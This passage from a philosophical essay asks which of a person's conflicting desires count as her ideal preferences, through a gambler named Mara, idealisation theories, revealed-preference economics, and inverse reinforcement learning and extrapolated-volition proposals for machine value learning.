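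The pattern of endorsement is symmetrical, since the table would have the same structure if we swapped the names of the procedures along with the preferences they lead to. A rule based only on which selves would endorse which procedures therefore has to treat the two alike. To favour argument, the rule would have to include a claim about argument itself, such as that reasons are a better guide than thrills, but idealisation was meant to provide this sort of judgement.

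Putting Mara through both procedures may not pick out one set of ideal preferences. If the later one determines what she prefers, then "argument, then immersion" and "immersion, then argument" are two new self-endorsing procedures with opposite results.

We can't simply let the actual Mara break the tie, because her own disposition, *R(s)*, depends on when we ask. In the morning she would choose argument, but at nine in the evening, with the phone in her hand, she might choose immersion. We could then ask which time of day she would trust for making this choice. Let *R₂(x)* be the time that *x* would pick. If the morning Mara would pick the morning and the evening Mara would pick the evening, we have the same problem one level up. A further function *R₃*, for how to choose between times of day, could have the same pattern. Each new disposition adds to the list of what Mara would choose under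 various conditions, but doesn't give us a reason to rely on one condition over another.

Taking a majority vote among Mara's possible selves doesn't work either, because the result depends on how finely we divide the procedures that produce them, and nothing about her dispositions settles that. Suppose a year of travel would also produce a Mara who trusted argument. Two of the three selves would then favour argument. But if immersion at a racecourse, at a card table and online counted as three separate procedures, immersion would win by three to two.

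The model is deliberately unfavourable to idealisation. With two procedures there are four patterns: both are self-endorsing, only argument is, only immersion is, or neither is, because each self would trust the other's procedure. If both selves trusted argument, Mara's counterfactual choices would agree, and a subjectivist could reasonably count this in favour of argument. How often real people's choices would agree is an empirical question, and nobody knows the answer.

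Agreement among idealised selves might not be enough. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that every version of him comes to accept it on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. His idealised selves would then agree, but many of us would want to say they were all mistaken. It is hard to see how a subjectivist could say this, since on the subjectivist view only the selves' own attitudes could make them wrong.

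### Whether one self could compare both lives

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that it is incoherent to imagine a self who knows both of Mara's possible lives from the inside and can judge between them. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change one's tastes, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Fully appreciating each life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one.

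Rosati also doubted that the actual person would have reason to care about the adviser's wishes. To understand how much the person hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults, the adviser must feel for them. If the actual person has no such feelings, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

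Rosati complained in part that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motivations. That seems right, and it means that an idealised Mara would start from her ideals as well as her urge. But it doesn't determine which of them should survive idealisation.

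Sobel (1994), who later defended idealisation against Enoch, argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is "unworkable". He claimed that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If an idealised agent lived all her possible lives in turn, her memories of the earlier ones would therefore bias her experience of the later ones. For example, a woman who has spent one life travelling the world can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in a village without ever having wondered about anywhere else.

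Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was for the agent to forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out Sobel's objections to this. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the agent might misjudge it from her new perspective. The process might also drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. An agent's outlook also changes over time, so she has a different idealised self for each moment of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice.

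Several replies require less of the judge. Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to difficulties, not that the adviser is impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only if the adviser has to know everything about the options. A theorist could instead require only the knowledge that the person herself is capable of having, or only what Rosati calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which she is free of distress and aware of the available information. Either standard rules out galaxy Joe, but neither lets us choose between argument and immersion, because Mara could be calm and well informed after either.

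According to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never make a mistake. Among the critics it surveys, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that someone can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. These are good points about easy comparisons, such as one commenter's contrast between a day spent with a good book and a day of beatings from angry baboons. Nobody needs to live through both to know which is better. Mara's two possible lives are harder to compare because people who knew each from the inside would disagree about its value.

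The LessWrong post, which is about a proposal for machines to extrapolate people's values, suggests a parliament. Its members would be versions of the agent from different starting times and paths of development, who would vote and trade with one another. They wouldn't need amnesia, because no member would have lived every life, but someone would have to choose the members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. In Mara's case, the outcome could depend on how many seats went to the selves that immersion produces.

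### Greenie and the choice of an ideal self

The philosopher Horne accepts that idealisation often fails to produce a single answer, and proposes that the actual self choose among the answers. His main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and good relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires well as a conservationist in the Andaman Islands, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology investor in Brussels. She might also satisfy them well as a violent eco-terrorist, with close comrades, absorbing plans and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in objective reasons can rule this last life out, but a subjectivist has no grounds for doing so if it satisfies Greenie's idealised desires equally well.

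A single ideal self that could appreciate all these lives might find them equally good and so have no advice to give. If there are several ideal selves, they disagree. The terrorist and the conservationist, for example, find each other repulsive, partly because they started from the same concern.

Horne objects to giving authority to the ideal self that most resembles the actual Greenie, because resemblance can be measured in many ways, such as by how many desires a self retains or how strong those desires are. He also thinks that every ideal self is Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning, so none is more truly her than another. And since we idealise because people's present desires are often misguided, it is strange to give a self authority for staying close to them.

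The selves could instead vote. Horne considers having each self rank *n* options and give *n* − 1 points to its favourite, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on. He expects such a vote to favour moderate options over terrorism, and he is fairly confident that some voting method could overcome the technical problems. He objects that Greenie could hardly ever work out the result, and that she might reasonably be unmoved by it if the selves supported the winning option for incompatible reasons. Subjectivism was attractive partly because it kept a person's reasons close to what motivates her.

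On Horne's own proposal, Greenie has reason to do what one of her possible ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to be if she were aware of all of them. That self acts like a trustee, who looks after her interests without taking orders from her. Horne gives Greenie the final say, even though her ignorance and confusion made idealisation necessary, because he thinks idealisation has already dealt with those faults. Every remaining candidate is informed and coherent, so the choice between them is up to her. He thinks people already reason a little like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become.

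Greenie can't switch freely between ideal selves once she has chosen. If she commits to climate science, her later ideal selves will be idealisations of someone who has made that commitment, and any that recommend investment banking will have considered what she would lose by changing course. This helps with Mara's case too, because her ideal self in the evening has to take into account that she installed a blocker that morning. But that self need not give the commitment much weight, since idealisation could change how much commitments matter to her.

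The proposal works well for Greenie's respectable careers, but for Mara it runs into the problem from the model, because the self she would choose to be may depend on whether she surveys the candidates in the morning or at night. Horne acknowledges that his solution requires the actual self to have a determinate response. If she doesn't, he has moved the indeterminacy from the ideal selves to the person choosing among them.

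Carlsmith also leaves the decision to the actual person, but he means a choice she really makes, not one she would make if she could see all her ideal selves. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. If the friend would become like Voldemort under conditions he had considered ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond. On this view, counterfactual selves are possible advisers whom a person can trust to different degrees. She partly creates her values by deciding which of them to listen to, and she can decide before she has all the information.

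This explains why a complete list of Mara's counterfactual choices would not make up her mind for her. It is less clear how her decision could then be better or worse. One reader replied to Carlsmith that nobody chooses advisers from a point outside herself, and that the chooser is as much a product of circumstances as the advisers are. Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how such choices avoid being arbitrary. He suggests that they at least differ from picking between two identical cereal boxes, because the person is not indifferent. But Mara isn't indifferent at nine in the evening either, so the lack of indifference can't be all that separates creating a value from giving in to an urge.

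### When refining one's values pays

Reflection can still be worthwhile. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to do better by her own standards if she refines her values before acting. She refines them by dividing an option into more specific versions that she had not previously distinguished and evaluating each one.

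Suppose Mara's best option for Saturday is to go out, which she values at 6. She could visit her sister or see a film, and without further thought she would be equally likely to do either. She thinks there is an even chance that on reflection she would find both worth 6, and an even chance that she would find one worth 8 and the other 4. The average is 6 in both cases, so she does not expect reflection to change how much she values going out in general. But after reflecting she can pick the better activity, which is equally likely to be worth 6 or 8, so she can expect a value of 7.

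The proof generalises this example. Let *u₁* and *u₂* be the values she would give the two versions, and let *q* be the probability of the first, given that she takes the option at all. The larger of *u₁* and *u₂* is never less than the average *qu₁* + (1 − *q*)*u₂*, and is greater whenever the two values differ. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Her present value for the option equals the average value she expects to give it after refinement. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
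- She thinks it possible that the two versions will differ in value.
- Neither version has a probability of zero, and she can choose between them.
- Refinement costs nothing.

London and Mohseni also consider the case without the last assumption. If each round of refinement has the same cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as great as its cost.

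Refinement can also resolve some conflicts between values without the agent deciding how much each one matters. Suppose Mara finds betting more exciting than going out, but going out is better for her savings. If she divides going out into seeing a film and joining a darts team, she may discover that darts is more exciting than betting and cheaper than seeing a film. She could then choose darts regardless of how she weighed excitement against money. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a nonzero chance if the agent's uncertainty leaves real room for it, but they don't claim that it is likely. Even if Mara found the darts team, she would not have settled whether her urge to bet deserved any weight.

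The reflection principle shows why the theorem can't settle whether argument or immersion leads to an agent's ideal preferences. Suppose Mara now values a year of betting at 2 and knows that immersion would lead her to value it at 9. The principle requires her present value to equal the average value she expects to have later, so she violates it. She could satisfy it by raising her present value to 9, but that would be sensible only if immersion would teach her something rather than merely change her. The altruist who knows what the novel would do to her is in the same position. London and Mohseni therefore restrict their result to changes that come from specifying more precisely what an agent already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform her preferences.

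### Harmless and harmful indeterminacy

An account of ideal preferences can leave some questions open without being defective. A commenter on gwern's summary of Sobel compares the value of a life with baldness. A good definition of "bald" should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs, and a good theory of well-being may be unable to rank certain pairs of lives. Greenie's possible lives as a climate scientist and as a conservationist are such a pair. She would do well in either career, and the self she would become in one could respect the other.

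Idealised selves can also disagree about details but agree about what to avoid. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium in the universe. If hardly any would, he can treat these as mistakes without knowing which self is the right one. Both of Mara's selves might agree that she should not bet her rent money or lie to her sister, and she could rely on that agreement whichever procedure she trusted.

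One argument for deferring to reflection on everything else as well is that she has nothing to lose by it. If all the procedures would agree, she learns her ideal preferences, and if they wouldn't, no outcome is better than another. Another reader of Carlsmith's objected that this is true only for someone whose values are still unformed. A committed altruist who leaves the matter to a procedure she barely understands may lose something she thinks worth fighting for. She would be safer using cautious procedures to fill in the details of her altruism while protecting the commitment itself.

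Mara can't protect her commitment in this way without assuming that it deserves protection. The procedures disagree about whether her urge should count at all, and each of the selves they would produce regards the other as the victim of a mistake. She most needs an answer to that same question, because she has to decide whether to install the blocker.

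## What actual choices can and cannot show

Mara installs the gambling blocker one morning, and at nine that evening she deletes it and bets. Nobody can observe what she would prefer after a year of argument or immersion, but her phone records both choices. Many economists treat such records as the best guide to what is good for a person, because relying on them takes less guesswork about the person's mind and leaves the judgement to that person.

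### Revealed preference

According to revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s, a person prefers *x* to *y* if she chooses *x* when she could have had *y*. If her choices are consistent and don't vary with irrelevant circumstances, an economist can summarise them in a single ranking and use it to measure her welfare. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) calls the ideal behind this anti-paternalist, since economists defer to people's own attitudes instead of imposing their own idea of what is good for them.

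*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) distinguishes two ways of understanding revealed preference theory. On the first, choices matter because they reveal the chooser's true objectives. On the second, choices guide us simply because they are choices, and a preference ranking only summarises them. The second fits the view that desires are dispositions to choose. But when someone's choices conflict, we can't use a summary of them to decide which to follow.

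The first reading has trouble accounting for choices based on false beliefs. The man who reached for bleach because he believed it was water did not prefer bleach to the juice beside it. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) rejects revealed preference theory. He holds that a preference is a person's overall comparison of her options, and that it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs.

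Choices also vary with circumstances that seem to have no bearing on what is good for the chooser. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and named a price for selling it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

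Both differences would be hard to defend as rational. But that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high, or whether the hungry worker or the full one chose the right snack.

### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that still works when choices conflict. They describe each choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant. Examples are the time of the choice and the order of options on a menu. Let *G* be the set of situations admitted as relevant to the chooser's welfare. Then *x* is unambiguously better than *y*, written *xP\*y*, if the chooser never chooses *y* in any situation in *G* where *x* is also available.

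This relation can't form a cycle if *G* includes situations offering every finite combination of options. Suppose that for Mara a film were better than betting, betting better than a walk, and a walk better than a film. If she were offered all three, she would choose none of them, because a better option would always be available. Bernheim and Rangel's assumptions rule this out. They also prove that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes implying that a person could have done better than an option she chose in an admitted situation.

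Suppose Mara can lock herself out of the betting site for one night, with no way back in. She would always choose the lock in the morning, but at nine in the evening, with the phone in her hand, she would always choose to bet.

| Situations admitted to *G* | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Morning only | An evening without betting is better |
| Evening only | An evening of betting is better |
| Both | Neither is better |

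Her choices are the same in all three rows. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case with this structure, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that we can't tell from choices alone which one to trust, and that we can count both and accept the ambiguity.

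If we included the time in the description of the options, Mara would choose between "betting, chosen in the morning" and its alternative, and later between two different options. This would remove the conflict, but each option would be available in only one situation, so no choice could guide another. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If Mara's sister were buying her a car, she could ask whether Mara would choose red or green, because the colour doesn't depend on who chooses it. But "chosen by Mara at nine in the evening" is no longer true of an option once her sister has chosen it. If her sister wants guidance from Mara's choices, she has to leave the time out of the description, and the conflict remains.

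Admitting both situations still leaves some clear verdicts. If Mara never stakes her rent when she could stake ten pounds instead, betting ten pounds is unambiguously better for her than betting the rent. But the standard doesn't settle whether she should bet at all. It also gives no verdict on Tomas, who gives away his brushes on one day and picks up borrowed paints on another. The definition of *P\** doesn't allow one choice to discredit another, because a single contrary choice in an admitted situation blocks a verdict.

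### Which choices to leave out

The verdicts become sharper if we leave some situations out of *G*, and Bernheim and Rangel think this is sometimes justified. They call a choice suspect if the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she wasn't paying attention or couldn't process the information. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes run over because they look left before stepping into the road, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

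They also apply this to addiction. They argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards, so that it malfunctions around cues linked with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices an addict makes around such cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. If seeing her phone at nine affects Mara this way, they could leave out her evening choices and conclude that she is better off not betting.

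This is a reasonable way to treat a gambler whose brain wrongly predicts what betting will be like. But Mara may still feel the urge to bet even if she accurately predicts what the evening will be like. Bernheim and Rangel add in a note that relevant impairments could include those that prevent people from "implementing desired courses of action". That would cover Mara only if we already knew that not betting was the course of action she desired.

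Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking Mara which of her choices should count, which they call a meta-choice, just adds one more choice situation. She would have to make the meta-choice before the evening, when she was as far from temptation as when she chose the lock, so it can't impartially decide between that choice and the one she makes in the evening. Adding it to *G* can only add conflicts. It would resolve a conflict only if we also removed the choice that lost, and justifying that removal by further choices leads to the same regress as Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Installing the blocker is both a meta-choice and an expression of her second-order desire.

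They also consider ignoring isolated anomalies and keeping whatever choices form a coherent pattern. But it is hard to decide how wide a pattern to look for, since any single choice is coherent on its own. A model that economists often use for self-control illustrates the problem. In it, a person gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by a factor β, which is less than 1. (A second factor, δ, discounts the future steadily, but we can ignore it here.) Suppose an evening's betting gives Mara 2 units of pleasure that night and takes away 3 the next day, and that β is 1/2.

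- At nine in the evening, betting is worth 2 − (1/2 × 3) = 0.5, so she bets.
- In the morning, the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future, so betting is worth 1/2 × (2 − 3) = −0.5, and she chooses the lock.

Many economists then apply a "long-run criterion", which drops β. Betting is worth 2 − 3 = −1 by this criterion, so Mara should not bet. But the model fits her behaviour equally well whether we treat β as a flaw in how she pursues her good or as part of what she cares about.

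Bernheim and Rangel show that for some decisions about spending over time, a version of the coherence rule supports a verdict close to that of the long-run criterion. If we count only choices that settle a whole plan at once, the best plan is the one that looks best at the first moment. This is because nobody can choose what has already happened, so we have no evidence of how a person's later selves would compare plans that differ in the past. The result therefore doesn't show that people see more clearly at the start.

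### Purified preferences and the inner rational agent

Other economists have been less willing to accept ambiguity. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", say that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this view, the task is to work out what the person would have chosen under those conditions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

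Sometimes it is uncontroversial that a choice goes against the chooser's preferences. If two energy companies sell exactly the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can assume she would rather have paid less. Infante and colleagues accept such cases, but point out that they involve an objective ranking of the options, which can be compared with the customer's choice. There is no such ranking of mugs and money, or of cake and fruit.

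Critics of preference purification object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. This agent has coherent preferences, but inattention or weak will stops it from acting on them. The critics reply that psychologists can explain why a shopper buys whatever is at the front of the counter by showing how the display directs her attention. Psychologists don't need to suppose that some particular distribution of attention would have revealed her true preference.

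Infante and colleagues test the idea with a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows what cake does to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. His choices could then vary with the display as Joe's do, and purification would have no underlying preference to recover. Mara's case is harder still, since more self-control would help her carry out a decision not to bet but would not help her decide whether to bet.

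Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned these criticisms, arguing that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without supposing that she has an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that these matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. Most people would say something similar about Mara, who regrets her evenings and lies to her sister about them.

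Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), fills in more of Joe's life. He values health but also small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place for both spontaneity and keeping resolutions. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman's inference relies on the regret Joe feels at the mirror. An economist had suggested privately that Joe could say which context best represents his true self, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that his idea of his true self may also depend on where he is when he answers.

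The reply is convincing about Joe, whose attitudes are evenly balanced, but less so about someone who regrets only one of the options. If Mara never regretted a quiet evening, even at nine o'clock, that would be good evidence about her. But it would be evidence about her feelings, which a record of choices leaves out. Tomas's shame after painting could also be just as one-sided.

Thoma agrees that the inner rational agent is implausible, but thinks purification can do without it. On her more charitable reading, purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given her underlying desires and commitments, whether or not she already has them. Thoma objects that even if rationality requires precise and consistent preferences, it may not determine which ones. Suppose someone choosing between a small flat with tasteful fixtures near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside changes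 her mind from day to day. Perhaps she ought to settle on a ranking, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular ranking she ought to settle on. Thoma calls the mistaken inference the precision fallacy, and notes that Bernheim and Rangel avoid it by allowing two options to remain unranked.

Mara's attitudes are not especially vague, but the same gap appears because consistency alone doesn't determine whether she should lose her urge or accept it. We might choose the change that alters less of her, but we would then have to decide how to compare losing a nightly urge with losing a wish tied to her sleep, her savings and her sister.

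### Letting people correct themselves

Economists can also ask people whether they regard their own choices as mistakes. The statistician Leonard Savage asked himself this in 1954 about a puzzle the French economist Maurice Allais had given him. Savage was inclined to choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

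| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

If one of the last 89 tickets comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. For the first eleven tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage concluded that he should treat the two choices alike, switched to Gamble 3, and regarded the switch as correcting an error. The table showed that he had to change one of his choices, but it did not show which one, since he could have restored consistency just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

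Other people don't always agree with Savage. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the same puzzle. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) reports a more systematic experiment. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. The answers had consequences, since the experimenters could use an adopted rule to make a choice for the participant. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they could revise the choices, give up the rule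 or leave the conflict as it was. Many wanted to follow the standard rules, and they revised their choices more often than they gave up the rules.

This is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the participants set the standard themselves. It also resembles discrediting, since people who revised a choice were not merely trading it off against the rule. Still, the experimenters observed only a further choice, made when participants could see the conflict. It showed that participants usually sided with the rule, but not whether they were right to. And Mara could learn from a rule of consistency only that her morning and evening choices are inconsistent.

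In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied a problem closer to Mara's. In a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, they gave some participants an app for setting daily time limits on other apps, starting the next day. Participants did not have to set limits and were not paid to do so. Over twelve weeks, those with the app spent about 22 minutes a day (around 16 per cent) less than the others on social media, browsers and video. Many people evidently want to restrict what they will do later, so Mara's blocker is not unusual.

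Allcott and his co-authors estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They derived this figure from the limits by using a model in which temptation makes people use their phones more than they would wish to in advance. The experiment measured how far people will go to restrict their own later behaviour, while the model assumed that the restriction reflects what they really want. The model may well be right about most people who scroll late into the night, but if Tomas had installed an app that hid every advertisement for art supplies, the same method would have classed his painting as a self-control problem.

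### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to make a machine learn what someone wants by watching her. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's description of it as "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour".

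People don't behave optimally, so researchers usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option *a* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is its reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. (This β is not the discount factor above.) If Mara bets on four evenings out of five, she is four times as likely to bet as not to. If β is 1, the reward for betting must exceed the reward for not betting by ln 4, or about 1.4. The machine would conclude that she prefers betting and that the evenings she doesn't bet are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when people repeat the same mistake, assuming random noise makes the inference inaccurate.

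They therefore ask what we could infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe her with a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and weaknesses. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that *any* reward function can be paired with a planner that explains her behaviour, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π.

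At least three quite different women could therefore have Mara's record:

| | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| The rational bettor | To do whatever she in fact does at each moment | She always picks the best option |
| The compulsive non-bettor | Evenings without betting | She behaves as she does whatever she wants |
| The contrary agent | The opposite of whatever she does | She always picks the worst option |

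All three agents could install the blocker in the morning and delete it at night. The rational bettor may want to do both, perhaps because she enjoys defeating the blocker, so installing it does not rule her out. The compulsive non-bettor installs it when the compulsion is weak, or as part of the compulsion. The contrary agent wants a phone without a blocker in the morning and a quiet evening later, and gets neither.

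A longer record of choices would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Such a policy is a complete list of her dispositions to choose, so the result applies to her counterfactual choices as well as her actual ones. The list also includes what she does when manipulated. If a betting company's messages reliably bring her back at nine, a naive observer may conclude that she likes what the company sells.

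Scientists usually reject absurd explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that simplicity doesn't help rule out the first woman, whose tastes seem oddly specific, or the third, who seems absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation of Mara's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to produce the rational bettor ("she wants whatever she does") or the contrary agent. A realistic account of her would almost certainly be longer, because it would have to specify both what she values and how far each of her biases distorts her choices.

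If *R* and *p* explain what Mara does, so do −*R* and a planner that treats every reward as its negative. The reversed program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity even to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the rival explanations exist, and that these explanations are simple if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that a sensible explanation must be more complex, citing the difficulty of measuring biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But even if the conjecture were false, a sensible explanation would be about as simple as its exact reverse.

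Someone who holds that desires are only dispositions to choose can reject the setup. On that view, no hidden reward lies behind Mara's choices, so the observer has nothing to get wrong. The view is consistent, but it makes Mara's predicament harder to describe. When she says that she bets although she doesn't really want to, she is claiming to be more like the second woman than the first. If dispositions are the only facts about what someone wants, and both women have the same dispositions, nothing could make her claim true.

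### What further assumptions buy

People judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation could establish them. Gabriel similarly argues that when machines learn values from large numbers of people, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the machines should learn from, and the people observed could be mistaken.

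One can assume a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific failings such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing the present. If we assume that Mara overvalues the present, her blocker becomes informative, because if she foresees that she will overvalue tonight's bet, she has a reason to prevent it. This inference depends mostly on the assumption that she *over*values the bet.

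It can also help to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be inferring from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which motive she had. Similarly, it would help to know whether Mara's evening bets depended on how much she expected to enjoy them or simply followed the sight of her phone. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent enjoyment, and we would no longer be relying on her choices alone.

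A third approach is to assume that people improve with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches someone discover what she likes, for example by trying different kinds of film. The observer sees which films she picks but not how much she enjoys them.

They first assume that the viewer has "no regret", which means that the average gap between what she gets and what she would get from the best option shrinks towards zero. If *R*(*a\**) is the reward for the best kind of film and *R*(*aₜ*) the reward for the one she picks on evening *t*, then over *T* evenings:

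Σ [*R*(*a\**) − *R*(*aₜ*)] ≤ *f*(*T*), where *f*(*T*)/*T* approaches zero

In that case the observer can guess that whatever she picked last time is best. His guesses are her own choices delayed by one evening, so in total they fall short by at most 1 + *f*(*T*), if we scale the rewards so that one bad guess loses at most 1. He will learn that she likes thrillers best, but not how much more she likes them than comedies, because a viewer who finds comedies nearly as good and one who can't stand them may both watch only thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can overcome this limit in general.

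They then assume that she ends up noisily rational, as in the formula above. She still sometimes picks lesser options, and the better an option is, the more often she picks it. If she settles on thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, and β is 1, she values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns. The observer can estimate these gaps from how often she picks each kind, and his average error shrinks as he sees more of her choices. He can learn from her lapses only because the assumption fixes how they relate to her values. If β were 2, the same choices would imply gaps half as large.

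These are real gains, and they suit someone who is learning about films. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the results also allow for a long period of poor choices. But both versions assume that the person ends up choosing what is best by her own standard, or at least most often. If Mara bets less each month until she stops, the observer will conclude that not betting was what she wanted all along. If she gives up on blockers and bets every night for ten years, he will conclude that she wanted to bet. After watching Tomas walk past galleries for twenty years, he will report that Tomas has learned he does not want to paint.

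## Proposals to extrapolate a person's considered values by machine

Since the early 2000s, several researchers have tried to design machines that would work out what people would stand by on reflection, rather than just what their behaviour suggests they want. To do this for Mara, a machine needs a way to tell which of her desires count. Its designers must either supply one or say where the machine should find it.

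### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known design and one of the oldest, Yudkowsky (2004) looks for a goal that people could safely give to a superintelligent machine. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it contains one. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was in it.

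The machine would use a readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, along with its other information about the world, to predict what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. For humanity as a whole, it would also model how people would have "grown up farther together", and it would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. But the problem of which desires have authority over others arises even for Fred alone.

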